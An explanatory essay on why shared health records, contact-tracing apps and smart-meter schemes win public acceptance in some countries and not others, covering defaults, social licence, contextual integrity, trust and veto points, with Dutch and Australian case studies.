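# Why the same data-sharing scheme is accepted in one place and rejected in another, and what that means for deploying AI

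## Three kinds of scheme and what it means to accept one

Governments, health services and energy companies run schemes that collect information from almost everyone in a population and share it to improve a service. Shared electronic health records let a hospital doctor read what a patient's family doctor has written. Contact tracing apps, which many countries launched during the COVID-19 pandemic, warned people who had spent time near someone infectious. Smart meters send a household's electricity or gas readings to a company without a home visit. Engineers in different countries have built these schemes in much the same way, but a design that the public accepts in one country can meet mass objections, a lawsuit or a hostile vote in parliament in another. The reasons matter to anyone planning such a scheme, and increasingly to governments that want to use artificial intelligence (AI) in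 public services.

### How the schemes work

A shared health record draws on the notes that every family doctor and hospital already keeps on its own patients, which normally nobody outside can read. A sharing scheme either copies part of those notes into a central database or leaves them where they are and assembles a combined record when a doctor asks for one. The amount shared varies a lot. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* (Bowden and Coiera, 2017) reviewed some systems that held little more than medicines and bad reactions to them, and others that opened the family doctor's complete file. The European Union's 2025 regulation on health data, which will apply in stages from March 2027, gives priority to patient summaries, prescriptions, records of medicines dispensed, medical images, test results and hospital discharge reports.

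The person reading the record is often a stranger to the patient, such as an emergency doctor or whoever is on duty at night. Patients who cannot speak for themselves, or who take many medicines, stand to gain most. A healthy thirty-year-old gains little for now but still runs a risk. *On moving targets and magic bullets* (Laurie, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2015) lists the main dangers as invasion of privacy, discrimination or stigma and the distress they cause, economic threats, and loss of trust. Removing names from the data reduces these risks but does not eliminate them, because no technique can guarantee anonymity.

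A contact tracing app usually relies on Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones. Each phone broadcasts a random code that changes every few minutes and stores the codes it receives from phones nearby. When a user of a centralised app reports a positive test, the phone uploads the codes it has received, and a server run by the health authority works out whom to warn. In a decentralised app, the phone uploads only the codes it has broadcast. Every other phone downloads these and checks them against the codes it has stored, so the authority never learns who met whom.

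A user who reports an infection to a contact-tracing app gets almost nothing in return. The benefit goes to the people who are warned and to those they would otherwise have infected, though a warning may also mean days at home without pay. The app can't record an encounter unless both people carry it. If 40 per cent of a population runs the app and people mix at random, both people have it in only 16 per cent of encounters (0.4 × 0.4). Enrolment therefore matters more than it does for a health record, which can help one patient even if nobody else has one.

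An old electricity meter shows a single figure that someone reads a few times a year. A smart meter typically records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, and half-hourly readings add up to 17,520 a year. They go to the company that runs the local wires or the one that sells the electricity, depending on the country. The company saves on visits and can manage its network better. The household gets bills based on actual use and may get cheaper power at night, but it usually pays for the equipment through its bills. The readings also show roughly when people get up, when they go out and whether the house is empty. People can't remove a meter as easily as they can delete an app, and one meter covers everybody in the house, including people not named on the contract.

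### Taking part by choice, by default or by law

An opt-in scheme includes only people who agree to take part, an opt-out scheme includes everyone who doesn't object, and a compulsory scheme gives no right to refuse. In the first two, the default decides whether people who do nothing are included. An app that is officially voluntary can come close to compulsory in practice if employers or restaurants insist on seeing it.

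A scheme may also set different rules at different stages. Bowden and Coiera describe hybrid records, which the health service creates without asking patients, but which a doctor needs the patient's permission to open. They also point out that people often confuse the consent rule with access control. An opt-in record protects privacy badly if any clinician can open it with hardly any auditing, whereas an opt-out record may be very secure if it makes clinicians prove who they are and why they are looking, and logs every visit. Comparing two schemes by their defaults alone misses these differences in access control.

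Primary use of health data is use for the patient's own care. Secondary use covers research, planning and commerce. The same record can serve both, and a patient may be glad for their doctor to use it but object to a drug company reading it. The European Union's regulation permits secondary use for purposes such as public health, official statistics and research, including the training of AI systems. It forbids use for advertising, for decisions about job offers, or for excluding people from insurance and credit. Critics call it function creep when a scheme adds a purpose after people have joined.

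Finally, each scheme has an operator, the body that runs it from day to day. The operator may be a ministry, a health service, a network company or a private contractor. People who would share their data with one of these might not share it with another.

### Five measures of acceptance

Accepting a scheme means letting it go ahead. Individuals do this by signing up or not objecting, and their representatives do it by voting for the scheme or taking no action against it. Researchers and officials measure acceptance in five ways, which sometimes give different results.

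Enrolment is the share of eligible people whom the scheme covers. The opt-out rate is the share who have formally objected. Active use counts people who use the scheme themselves, such as by logging in to read their record or keeping the app switched on. Political survival means the scheme is still running after elections, court cases and scandals. Surveyed trust is whether people tell pollsters they trust the scheme. Unlike the other four, it measures opinion, and people who distrust a scheme often stay in it.

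Suppose the health service in a region of one million adults creates a shared record for everyone, posts a leaflet about it and lets people object.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Enrolment after two years | 985,000 adults (98.5%) |
| Opt-out rate | 15,000 adults (1.5%) |
| Active use | 60,000 adults have looked at their own record (6%) |
| Surveyed trust | 35% trust the service to keep the record private |
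| Political survival | A new government closes the scheme in its third year, after an insurer buys extracts |

The minister who launched the scheme could cite a figure to call it one of the most popular in the country, and the minister who closed it could cite another to say that almost nobody wanted it. If the region had asked people before enrolling them, perhaps 30 per cent would have signed up. Enrolment would have been more than two thirds lower, even if nobody's opinion of the scheme had been different.

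Published figures have the same problem. Bowden and Coiera's table of the share of patients who opted out includes a Dutch region that had moved to opt-in, and its entry is the 51 per cent who had not opted in. Those people may have refused, forgotten, or never heard of the scheme, so the figure should not be compared with the share who actively opted out elsewhere.

Active use also needs care as a measure, because doctors are the main users of shared records. In the same review, family doctors in Scotland opened shared records about fourteen times as often as those in England, though hardly any patients in either country had opted out. A system can have few opt-outs even if professionals ignore it. Active use hardly applies to smart meters, which work whether or not the household looks at them. Survival is also an imperfect measure, since a scheme may last because people like it or because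 no court, regulator or chamber of parliament had the power to stop it.

### Legitimacy

Acceptance concerns what people do, whereas legitimacy concerns whether a scheme has a rightful claim to operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe that it is. Researchers can look for this perceived legitimacy with a survey. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if it meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe about it.

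The political theorist David Beetham took a position between them, arguing that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people under it. Suppose patients believe that what they tell a doctor should serve their care, and a health service secretly sells their records to insurers. If nobody finds out, patients may still see the service as legitimate, but by Beetham's test it no longer is, because it could not justify the sale in terms of what they believe. A survey of the whole population can also mislead by averaging out the views of a minority that has good reason to distrust the authorities.

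Taebi (2016) makes a similar distinction in the philosophy of technology. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* argues that studies of public acceptance miss some morally relevant features of risky technologies, especially when the risks cross borders or fall on later generations. Its example is nuclear waste, where many of the people at risk are not yet born. Data schemes have a milder version of this problem. For example, genetic results in one patient's file reveal something about her brother, who was not asked whether he accepts the scheme.

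Neither consent nor a legal basis guarantees that the public will accept a data-sharing scheme. Laurie and colleagues argue that the only real power consent gives people is the power to say no, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the lawful and legitimate use of data. care.data, an English plan to gather patient records centrally, had a legal basis, but a public outcry still halted it. Writers on health data therefore use the term "social licence" for the public permission that the law alone cannot supply.

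Political scientists also divide legitimacy by where it comes from. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, bases two kinds on Abraham Lincoln's phrases. Decisions have input legitimacy, or government "by the people", when they express what the people want. They have output legitimacy, or government "for the people", when they serve the common interest, which for Scharpf includes limits on what a majority may do to everyone else. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, objected that this leaves out what happens between the demand and the result, inside the "black box" of government, and called the missing part throughput legitimacy. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

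All three authors were writing about states and the European Union, but the division also works well for data schemes. Input is about who decided, for example whether parliament voted or a ministry signed a contract and told people afterwards. Throughput is about how fairly the operator runs the scheme, including whether a patient can find out who opened her record and whether there are independent checks. Output is about what the scheme delivered, and for shared records there was surprisingly little evidence of this. Bowden and Coiera searched for studies published up to the end of 2014 and found 22. None measured the effect on the quality or safety of care, although a few reported fewer repeat tests or avoidable admissions. They concluded that the evidence was weak largely because researchers had not looked for it.

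Political scientists often assume that input and output can make up for each other, so that good results compensate for a lack of consultation, or a clear public mandate compensates for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that throughput is different because bad procedure can discredit a scheme that has both a mandate and results, but careful procedure cannot make a scheme legitimate if nobody chose it or it achieves nothing. If they are right, safeguards are better at preventing a loss of legitimacy than at creating it.

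### What a comparison can show

Nobody can assign countries at random to an opt-in or an opt-out health record, so most of the evidence comes from comparing a few places. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, explains that linking two things, such as the default and the level of enrolment, requires holding constant everything else that might matter. Experiments come closest to this, followed by statistical analysis of many cases. Lijphart ranks comparison of a few countries as the weakest of the three methods because it involves "many variables, small number of cases".

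The main factors that might explain why a scheme succeeds or fails are the default, the safeguards, the operator, prior trust in government, and who had the power to say no. If each factor had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations. A study of a dozen countries would have no example of at least 20 of them, and several explanations would fit the dozen equally well.

Lijphart's best remedy is to choose cases that are alike in most respects and differ in the one under study. Two neighbouring countries with similar health systems and different defaults make a better test than two countries chosen arbitrarily. Regions of one country can be better still, because they share a government, a press and a body of law. One country that changes its own design generally gives more control than a pair of similar countries, though the control is never perfect, since in Lijphart's words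 "the same country is not really the same at different times". A government that replaces opt-in with opt-out often makes other changes in the same year, such as running an advertising campaign, passing a privacy law or moving the scheme to a new agency. If enrolment then triples, the new default is the obvious explanation, but the other changes may have contributed. If a scandal caused the redesign, public attitudes have changed as well.

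The choice of cases can also mislead. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, took three well-known studies that had looked only at cases where the outcome of interest occurred, and tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to the outcome. The conclusions changed every time. Research on data-sharing schemes is prone to the same mistake, because most of the schemes people write about are ones that failed. If every famous failure involved a private company with access to the data, that would suggest a cause only if most of the successful schemes, which few researchers have studied, did not. *Insights and Pitfalls*, another article on selection bias, traces some of the disputes about it to disagreement over which outcome is being explained. The same disagreement can arise here because studies use five different measures of acceptance. A scheme with high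 enrolment that a court later struck down is a success in one study and a failure in another.

The opposite error is to drop an explanation as soon as one country fails to fit it. Lijphart admits he did this when he used the stable six-party Netherlands of the interwar years against a general claim about party systems. Explanations of this kind describe what usually happens. A country with little trust in its government and high uptake of an app weakens the idea that trust drives uptake, but it takes several such countries to refute it.

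## Five explanations of why a scheme succeeds in one place and fails in another

Researchers in different fields favour different explanations. Psychologists and behavioural economists start with the default, because they study what people do when offered a choice. Medical ethicists ask whether the people behind a scheme have earned public permission for it. Privacy theorists look at who receives the data, and political scientists look at who could have blocked the plan. The explanation that acceptance depends entirely on prior trust in government belongs to no particular field and has the least developed theory of the five.

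### The default

Most people keep the default option, whatever they think of it. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, take three reasons for this from earlier research. People read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement). Keeping it takes less effort than switching (ease). People also tend to judge alternatives against what they already have, and feel giving it up as a loss (endowment).

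Organ donation is the standard example. In a 2003 comparison of countries, consent was in the high nineties per cent where people had to opt out and only in the tens where they had to opt in. The opt-in and opt-out forms can differ by a single word. These figures count people who consented or whose consent the law presumed, not transplants, so they correspond to enrolment in a data scheme rather than use of it.

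Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from experiments that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, with 73,675 participants. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 sets where people said yes or no, the gain was about 27 percentage points. Healthy-eating nudges, such as smaller plates, had an average effect of only 0.23 standard deviations in another analysis they cite. They also checked whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished and found that, if anything, the missing results were those showing large effects.

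On the scale used for yes-or-no choices, if 30 per cent of people would join a scheme unprompted, an average effect would raise that to about 63 per cent. That is a big gain, but well short of the 95 per cent or more that some opt-out registers reach. One likely reason is that participants in many experiments have to look at the question, whereas a government can enrol millions of people who never see it.

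The effect also varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no statistically significant effect, and two showed a negative one. Nearly all of this variation (98 per cent) reflected real differences between studies rather than chance in who took part. Two trained raters scored how strongly each design conveyed an endorsement, from 0 to 2, and each extra point went with an effect 0.32 standard deviations larger. The gap between no endorsement and a clear one was therefore 0.64 standard deviations, almost as large as the average effect, though the raters judged the designs and did not ask the participants. The ease of opting out made no measurable difference, but the experiments hardly varied it. Governments do vary it. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

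If endorsement matters this much, the strength of a default depends on who sets it. *Choice architecture 2.0* (Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox, 2017) describes a field study in which about a third of the employees who stayed in a default pension plan did so because they thought it was recommended. It also lists several studies in which defaults failed or backfired when participants distrusted the people who set them. In autumn 2016 the lower house of the Dutch parliament narrowly passed a bill to make organ donation opt-out from 2020. Over the next month, roughly 40 times as many people as usual registered a refusal, including some who had previously agreed to donate. The default had not yet changed, so people were reacting to the plan. Krijnen and colleagues suspect that many saw it as coercion. But the spike was temporary, and 40 times a small monthly number can still be a small share of the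 population, so the episode doesn't show that the new default would have failed.

A default's influence also depends on how long people take to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. The default had more influence on people who decided quickly, and little or none on those who took longer. People give a few seconds of attention to a leaflet that arrives with the advertising. They give more to a front-page scandal, which might therefore weaken the default's influence, although the experiments tested single decisions, not responses to months of news.

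People who think the default matters most expect enrolment to rise from a minority of the population to nearly all of it when a ministry switches a scheme from opt-in to opt-out, even if the safeguards, the operator and the level of trust stay the same. People who favour the other explanations would expect some of those newly enrolled to opt out.

### Safeguards and social licence

On this explanation, a scheme fails because it lacks a social licence, even if its legal basis is sound. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) traces that idea to two sources. The sociologist Everett Hughes wrote that society gives certain occupations, such as medicine, a licence to carry out particular activities. Writers on corporate responsibility used the term "social licence to operate" for companies such as Australian mining firms, which can obey every regulation and still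 face protests and costly delays if people think they behave badly.

Carter and colleagues name three conditions for a licence in health research. There must be reciprocity, which starts with communication in both directions; nobody should be exploited; and the work must serve the public good, which may include economic growth as long as somebody can hold the researchers to account. Reasonable citizens who disagree with a decision should still be able to see both the result and how officials reached it as defensible. Consultation that starts after the experts have made up their minds doesn't count, because its purpose is to persuade.

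Carter and colleagues recognise that hardly anyone reads the safeguards. Earlier studies of why people join medical research found that participants paid little attention to the details of consent forms and relied on cues, such as who was asking, whether the institution had a good reputation, and whether the project seemed decent and safe. A careful form still helped because it suggested that somebody was taking care. If this is right, a safeguard wins support only when people can see some sign of it. Even an excellent audit system will do little for enrolment if no patient has heard of it. A well-designed leaflet may also persuade many people to join a scheme that hardly deserves their support.

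In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the Houses of Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the usual goal of raising trust. Her example is the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," she says, so what matters first is whether the person or institution is trustworthy. This is a claim about how people ought to trust, and it bears on legitimacy in the normative sense. It explains why people accept a scheme only if the public can usually tell who deserves trust, at least in the long run. The Madoff case suggests that this can take a very long time.

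The best evidence for this explanation is that lawful, well-funded schemes, including England's care.data, have collapsed after officials assumed that people who supported medical research would support a research database. Carter and colleagues point out that most of what is known about such support comes from people who agreed to a particular study, often because they had the illness being studied. Those people had a consent form, a named project and some prospect of benefit, none of which is offered by a central database whose future uses nobody can list.

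The social licence explanation risks being circular. If protest is the only sign that a scheme lacked a licence, then the missing licence is just another name for the protest. The explanation becomes testable when a researcher checks for reciprocity, non-exploitation and public benefit before the outcome is known. If it is right, a government should be able to rescue an unpopular scheme by adding independent oversight and real consultation, without changing the default or the operator, and a careless scheme should lose support in a country where people trust the state. Anyone who thinks prior trust decides the outcome would reject both predictions.

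### The operator and the flow of data

Patients tell a doctor things they would not tell an employer, and they usually don't mind when the doctor shares this information with a surgeon. A theory of privacy as secrecy has trouble explaining why they accept that sharing. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed asking instead whether information moves in a way that suits the setting in which people gave it. Even *The danger of contextual integrity*, a critique, describes this as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

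Nissenbaum (2019) gives a full statement of the theory in a later paper, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. To describe a flow of information, she argues, one has to name five things: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). The terms might be that the subject agrees, that the recipient keeps a confidence, that the law requires it, or that somebody pays. Each setting has norms about which combinations are acceptable, and a flow that breaks them violates privacy.

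For example, a woman tells her family doctor in confidence about her depression. She is both the subject and the sender of the information, and the doctor is the recipient. A sharing scheme then copies the diagnosis to a national agency, which licenses it to an insurer. The subject and the type of information are the same, but the sender is now the agency, the recipient is a company she has never dealt with, and the terms have changed from "in confidence" to "unless she objects". Someone who asks only whether the data were sensitive, or whether she had a chance to refuse, will miss most of what she is angry about.

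Consent is therefore only one of many possible terms. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that clearer notices would not fix the model in which companies inform people and let them choose, because nobody can understand all the facts that a real choice would require. She wanted substantive rules on who may receive what. Two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin support the descriptive half of the theory. They presented people with short scenarios, systematically varied the details, and found that all five kinds of detail mattered. When a scenario left one out, people filled the gap in different ways.

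Nissenbaum presumes that the established norm is right, but allows that a new flow of information can be justified. She compares the two by whose interests each serves, how each fares by ethical and political values, and whether each helps the setting fulfil its purpose. The purpose of health care is to keep people well. If patients fear that their records will reach employers, some will lie to their doctors or stay away, and those with infections may pass them on. The same reasoning can support reporting a patient's infectious disease to public health officials without the patient's consent. Nissenbaum admits that established norms may be the ones that suit the powerful, and hopes that the comparison would expose this.

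Nissenbaum's theory is most often applied to data schemes when commercial gain is involved. She objects to market terms entering a setting that has other purposes, though not to selling as such. Vezyridis and Timmons, in *Understanding the care.data conundrum*, use her framework to argue that the state was acting as a data broker by opening public health records to commercial recipients. They point out that academic and not-for-profit databases such as QResearch also draw on British family doctors' records and never met comparable opposition. This is a useful comparison because the country and type of data are the same and the recipients differ. But the government had also made care.data compulsory for doctors' practices and posted a leaflet about it to households, so far more people had a reason to notice it.

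Nissenbaum allows norms to vary between cultures and over time, so this explanation can attribute a scheme's success in one country and failure in another to different norms. People may accept a private insurer holding their health records where insurers have always paid the doctors, but object where the state has. This flexibility also makes it easy to explain any failure after the fact, because a critic can always find a norm that the scheme broke. Researchers therefore have to establish the local norms first, ideally with scenarios like Martin and Nissenbaum's. If they do, the explanation predicts that changing the recipient will change the response even when the default, the safeguards and the government stay the same, and that better encryption will not satisfy people who object to where the data are going.

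### Trust that was there already

On this account, citizens judge a scheme by whether they already think the authorities are competent and mean well, not by studying the scheme itself. Two governments could launch identical apps and get opposite results, because the result depends on decades of history that no designer can change. The idea is old, and *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) begins with Confucius telling a disciple that a ruler needs weapons, food and trust, and should give up weapons first and food next if he cannot keep all three.

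The closest experimental support concerns how people judge a policy by who is behind it. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers asked American adults and practising policymakers about the ethics of behavioural interventions, which include opt-out defaults. People found these tools more ethical when the example suited their politics, but the difference disappeared without partisan cues. So an argument about opt-out can be an argument about the government that proposes it. This doesn't show that trust in the state drives uptake, because party sympathy differs from confidence in the authorities, and someone who calls a tool unethical may still not fill in a form to refuse it.

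The studies of distrusted defaults that Krijnen and colleagues collected are consistent with this, and they suggest that trust may work partly through the default rather than in competition with it. People who believe the authorities have their interests at heart give weight to the recommendation a default implies, while people who don't may take it as a warning. The findings on research volunteers also fit, since people who rely on an institution's good name instead of the small print are using prior trust, though Carter and colleagues draw a different lesson from those findings.

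Eight years after O'Neill's lectures, BBC Radio 4 introduced a new interview with her by noting that levels of trust had stayed "remarkably consistent" through a long run of political scandals and financial crises. If trust is that stable, a planner can measure it before launch and treat it as fixed, as this explanation requires. But stable trust cannot explain why the same public accepts one scheme and rejects another three years later. The reason may be that people trust their health service and distrust their interior ministry, which is probably true, but then the explanation depends on who operates the scheme rather than on general confidence in the state.

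The strong form of this view implies two predictions that its rivals would reject. Countries should rank in roughly the same order on trust surveys taken before launch as on later uptake, whatever designs they chose. And a single country should respond in much the same way to a health record, a tracing app and a smart meter. However, countries whose citizens trust the state often have good courts and strong regulators too, so high uptake there could be due to those safeguards rather than trust.

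### Who had the power to say no

Political scientists who study vetoes look first at who can block a scheme, rather than at the public. A scheme has to pass a series of decisions, and it fails if someone who controls one of them has a reason to stop it. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change policy. A British-style single-party government counts as one veto player, a three-party coalition counts as three, and an upper house with real powers can add another. Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each one becomes more united internally, which leaves a proposer fewer waverers to win over.

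The classic case study, Immergut's *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990), compares Sweden, France and Switzerland. In 1929 all three governments did little more in health insurance than subsidise voluntary funds. Politicians in each country later proposed similar reforms, and leading private doctors opposed them each time. By 1970 Sweden had national insurance, fee controls and hospital doctors on state salaries. France had national insurance and fee controls, and Switzerland had neither.

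The strength of the doctors doesn't explain the different outcomes. More than 90 per cent of Swedish doctors belonged to a single association, while at most 60 per cent of French doctors belonged to one of several quarrelling associations. Sweden also had the fewest doctors for its population, which should have helped them bargain. Yet Swedish doctors lost most heavily, because a government with a secure majority in parliament left them nowhere to appeal. Immergut concludes that the power to block a policy comes from veto points in the political system, not from particular groups in society.

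Her French evidence comes close to the kind of test Lijphart recommends, which compares one country before and after a change. Until 1958, governments depended on shifting coalitions, and doctors sat in several of the parties those coalitions needed. The insurance funds drafted bills to control fees, but no party dared to introduce them. The constitution of 1958 let the executive legislate by decree. Within two years the new government had imposed fee controls and reorganised the hospitals, and it held firm even when an absolute majority of deputies backed alternative proposals. The medical profession had hardly changed in the meantime, but Charles de Gaulle had also come to power, so the new constitution may not explain the whole difference.

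In Switzerland, voters held the veto. In 1949 a bill for compulsory insurance for low earners passed one chamber unanimously and the other with three votes against, but then lost a referendum. The organisations in favour had far more members than those against. But only about 40 per cent of Swiss voters usually turn out, and better-off people, who had little to gain from the bill, vote more than the rest. After that, officials designed their reforms to avoid a referendum, and dropped compulsory insurance from the next reform. This makes the theory harder to test, because a country with many veto points may have few failed schemes if people don't propose schemes they expect to be blocked.

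A larger sample provides some support. Gilardi et al. (2009) followed the spread of a health care reform through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that early adopters tended to have few veto players. They also found that governments were more likely to act when their existing policy was working badly and when other countries' experience was encouraging, so institutions were not the only factor.

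Care.data doesn't fit the theory well, because no veto player on Tsebelis's count blocked it. Both parties in Britain's coalition government had backed the law behind the scheme, yet it stalled in 2014 after public and professional protest. One answer is to include veto points outside the constitution. Family doctors hold the records, so a scheme that needs their cooperation gives them a say in whether it goes ahead, whatever the law obliges them to do. This answer is sensible, but if we add a veto point every time a scheme fails, the theory can explain any outcome.

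Unlike the other explanations, this one does not depend on public opinion. Two countries with the same attitudes, defaults and safeguards should get different results if a court or an upper house can intervene in only one of them, and an unpopular scheme should last where nobody can stop it. Veto players can also block the repeal of a scheme that is already running, so the country that had the most trouble launching it may also find it the hardest to abolish.

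### A quiet launch by a distrusted operator

Suppose a ministry gets a law authorising a shared health record through parliament in a late sitting. It gives the contract to a company that lost patients' files two years earlier, enrols everyone, and explains on a web page how to object. Defenders of the five explanations would predict different outcomes and give the minister different advice.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would rescue the scheme |
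|---|---|---|
| Default | Well over 90 per cent stay enrolled, because few people notice. Objections jump if the launch becomes news. | Keeping the default and staying out of the headlines |
| Safeguards and social licence | The scheme is lawful but meets growing protest once people learn its terms. | Independent oversight and consultation before a relaunch, even with the same company |
| Operator | People object to the company and to anyone it might sell to, more than to the sharing itself. | Moving the records to a body that patients already expect to hold them |
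| Prior trust | Objections are heavy where people distrust the state as well as the company, and light where they trust the state. | Very little in the short run |
| Veto points | The scheme survives, liked or not, unless a court, an upper house or the doctors have both the power and a reason to stop it. | A deal with whoever can block it, or a route around them |

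## Shared patient records: does a low opt-out rate show acceptance?

Australia, France and Germany each replaced an opt-in patient record with an opt-out one, and enrolment jumped. The Netherlands switched from opt-out to opt-in, and enrolment fell. These four cases strongly support the explanation that enrolment depends on the default.

When people's records are shared unless they opt out, rarely more than one in ten objects. Ministers tend to present this as public support, while critics reply that most people threw away the letter about the scheme. The opt-out rate would be low in either case, so it can't show which side is right.

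### The Dutch record: few objections and a unanimous rejection

The Dutch scheme ran an index, the national switch point, which showed which family doctors and pharmacies held data on each citizen. The medical files were not gathered in one place, but a doctor treating that citizen elsewhere could look up parts of them. In November 2008 the health ministry sent every household a letter explaining the plan and how to object. By spring 2011 almost 60 per cent of health professionals had joined and the scheme covered about 8.5 million people, according to a news summary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That was half the population, because patients entered the index only when their own doctor or pharmacy connected to it, so the figure reflects choices by doctors and pharmacists at least as much as choices by patients.

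The scheme still lacked a law. The Eerste Kamer's *Elektronische informatie-uitwisseling in de zorg* (2011), the official record of a Dutch Senate debate on 29 March 2011, includes the case for one made by the health minister, Edith Schippers. She told senators that surveys showed support of between 75 and 90 per cent, and that the low share of objectors, 2.7 per cent, confirmed this. She then wondered whether such figures depended on how the question was asked or how much effort it took to object. A Socialist senator complained that nobody could tell which surveys she meant, or what the researchers had been asked to find out. Heleen Dupuis, of Schippers's own party, the VVD, recalled that the 2008 letter was not even addressed to people by name and that they had to work hard to opt out.

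Schippers said her ministry had chosen opt-out mainly to keep down paperwork and costs. Dupuis replied that a patient's right to decide what happens to her data was too basic to give up for convenience. The data protection authority also held that the exchange legally needed either each patient's explicit consent or an act of parliament, and the scheme had neither. The authority had tolerated this only because a bill was on its way, and the ministry had by then been enrolling people by default for more than two years in a system that did not yet have a legal basis.

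Labour's spokeswoman said that people kept citing the eight million already connected, and the money already spent, as though it were too late for the Senate to reject the law. They were using enrolment as an argument for the law as well as a measure of how people felt about the scheme.

Most of the senators' other complaints had little to do with what patients thought. They had asked for proof that a national system would do more good than regional ones, and felt they had not received it. They worried that one large system would attract attackers, and they had seen too many government computer projects fail. The Socialists argued that 95 per cent of the exchange in health care is one professional sending information to another, while the switch point was built for looking information up. Most parties wanted to start with regional systems that followed national standards, and build up from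 there.

Schippers made two late concessions. The scheme would start with medicines only, and after a transition of nine to twelve months it would become opt-in, with everyone who had not agreed removed from the index. The senators welcomed opt-in, but several asked what would be left of the bill after so many changes. On 5 April 2011 they rejected it unanimously. Two years earlier, the Senate had also forced the government to drop compulsory smart meters.

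Individuals and their representatives had responded to the same scheme in opposite ways. The veto-point explanation fits this fairly well, since the lower house had passed the bill and the upper house stopped it. But a theory based on counting parties would not have predicted that the minister's own party would vote against her, and it does not explain the senators' motives. The senators were largely concerned about safeguards and about legitimacy in the normative sense. Even if nobody had objected to the scheme, that would not have given it a legal basis or proved its benefit.

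The network kept running after the vote but became private, as Schippers had warned it would without a law. VZVZ, an association of care providers, took over from the state agency in 2012 with money from health insurers, and doctors and pharmacists began asking patients for permission. In the region that Bowden and Coiera tabulated, 49 per cent had agreed, whereas under opt-out about 97 per cent of the public had not opted out. An association of family doctors sued to stop the private network and lost in the Supreme Court in 2017. In spring 2020, early in the pandemic, the government temporarily let emergency doctors look up the records of patients who had never recorded a choice.

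The fall from 97 to 49 per cent is what we would expect if people tend to stay with the default, but it doesn't cleanly measure the default's effect because the operator, the legal basis and the public mood changed at the same time.

### Australia: the same record, five times the objections

Australia launched its shared patient record, later renamed My Health Record, as an opt-in scheme in 2012. *Transitioning from opt-in to opt-out*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's inquiry report, explains why enrolment stalled. A government review in December 2013 found just over one million users and slowing growth. Doctors saw no point in opening a system that held few of their patients, and because doctors ignored it, patients saw no point in joining. Registering people also took up consultation time. By August 2018 only 24 per cent of Australians had a record, and some of them had not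 chosen to have one, because the government had enrolled nearly a million people in a trial.

The trial ran in four areas from March to October 2016. In Northern Queensland and in the Nepean Blue Mountains, on the western edge of Sydney, the health department created a record for everyone who did not object. In the other two areas, in Western Australia and around Ballarat in Victoria, people still had to opt in, and the department tried new ways of persuading them to register. The trial aimed to find out how the public reacted to opt-out, whether doctors used the system more when most of their patients had a record, and what practical problems came up. The two opt-out areas had about 971,000 people, and 1.9 per cent of them opted out.

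The independent evaluators also interviewed residents, most of whom were positive once somebody had explained the scheme. They said they would never have registered themselves, and many had assumed that their doctors already shared this information. More health organisations signed up in the opt-out areas than in the others. The share of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people with a record stayed low, so automatic enrolment did not reach everyone it was supposed to help. The evaluators recommended opt-out for the whole country, and the government agreed in its 2017 budget.

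The national opt-out period opened on 16 July 2018. The agency in charge was run by Tim Kelsey, who had earlier led England's care.data. Within days, the media widely reported that a clause in the 2012 law let the agency release records to police and other enforcement bodies without a court order, for example to investigate a crime or protect public revenue. The agency replied that it had never done so and that its own policy required a court order. Critics answered that the agency could change its policy at any time. They also discovered that cancelling a record did not delete it, because the law required the contents to be kept until 30 years after the person's death.

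The health minister, Greg Hunt, promised to amend the law. He moved the opt-out deadline from 15 October to 15 November, and then to 31 January 2019. In November 2018 parliament passed the changes, which required police to get a court order for records, let people delete their records permanently, and barred insurers and employers from using them. By the final deadline, about 2.5 million people, or 9.9 per cent, had opted out.

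| | Trial areas, 2016 | Whole country, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Opt-out | Opt-out |
| Police access without a court order | Allowed by law | Allowed until November 2018, then forbidden |
| Time to object | Under two months | Six and a half months |
| News coverage | Mostly local | Months of national controversy |
| Opted out | 1.9% | 9.9% |

Comparing Australia's trial with its national rollout is close to what Lijphart recommends, which is comparing a country with itself. The default was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference in response. The safeguards cannot explain it on their own either, because the clause about the police also applied in Northern Queensland in 2016, where hardly anyone objected to it, and objections kept rising after the government promised to remove it. About 1.1 million people had opted out by October 2018, so more than half of the final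 total came later. Some of that was a rush before the deadline, but the result still supports the claim by Carter and colleagues that people respond more to signs of care or carelessness than to the rules. The government treated the trial as a forecast, although it had measured how Australians react to opt-out when there is no public argument about it.

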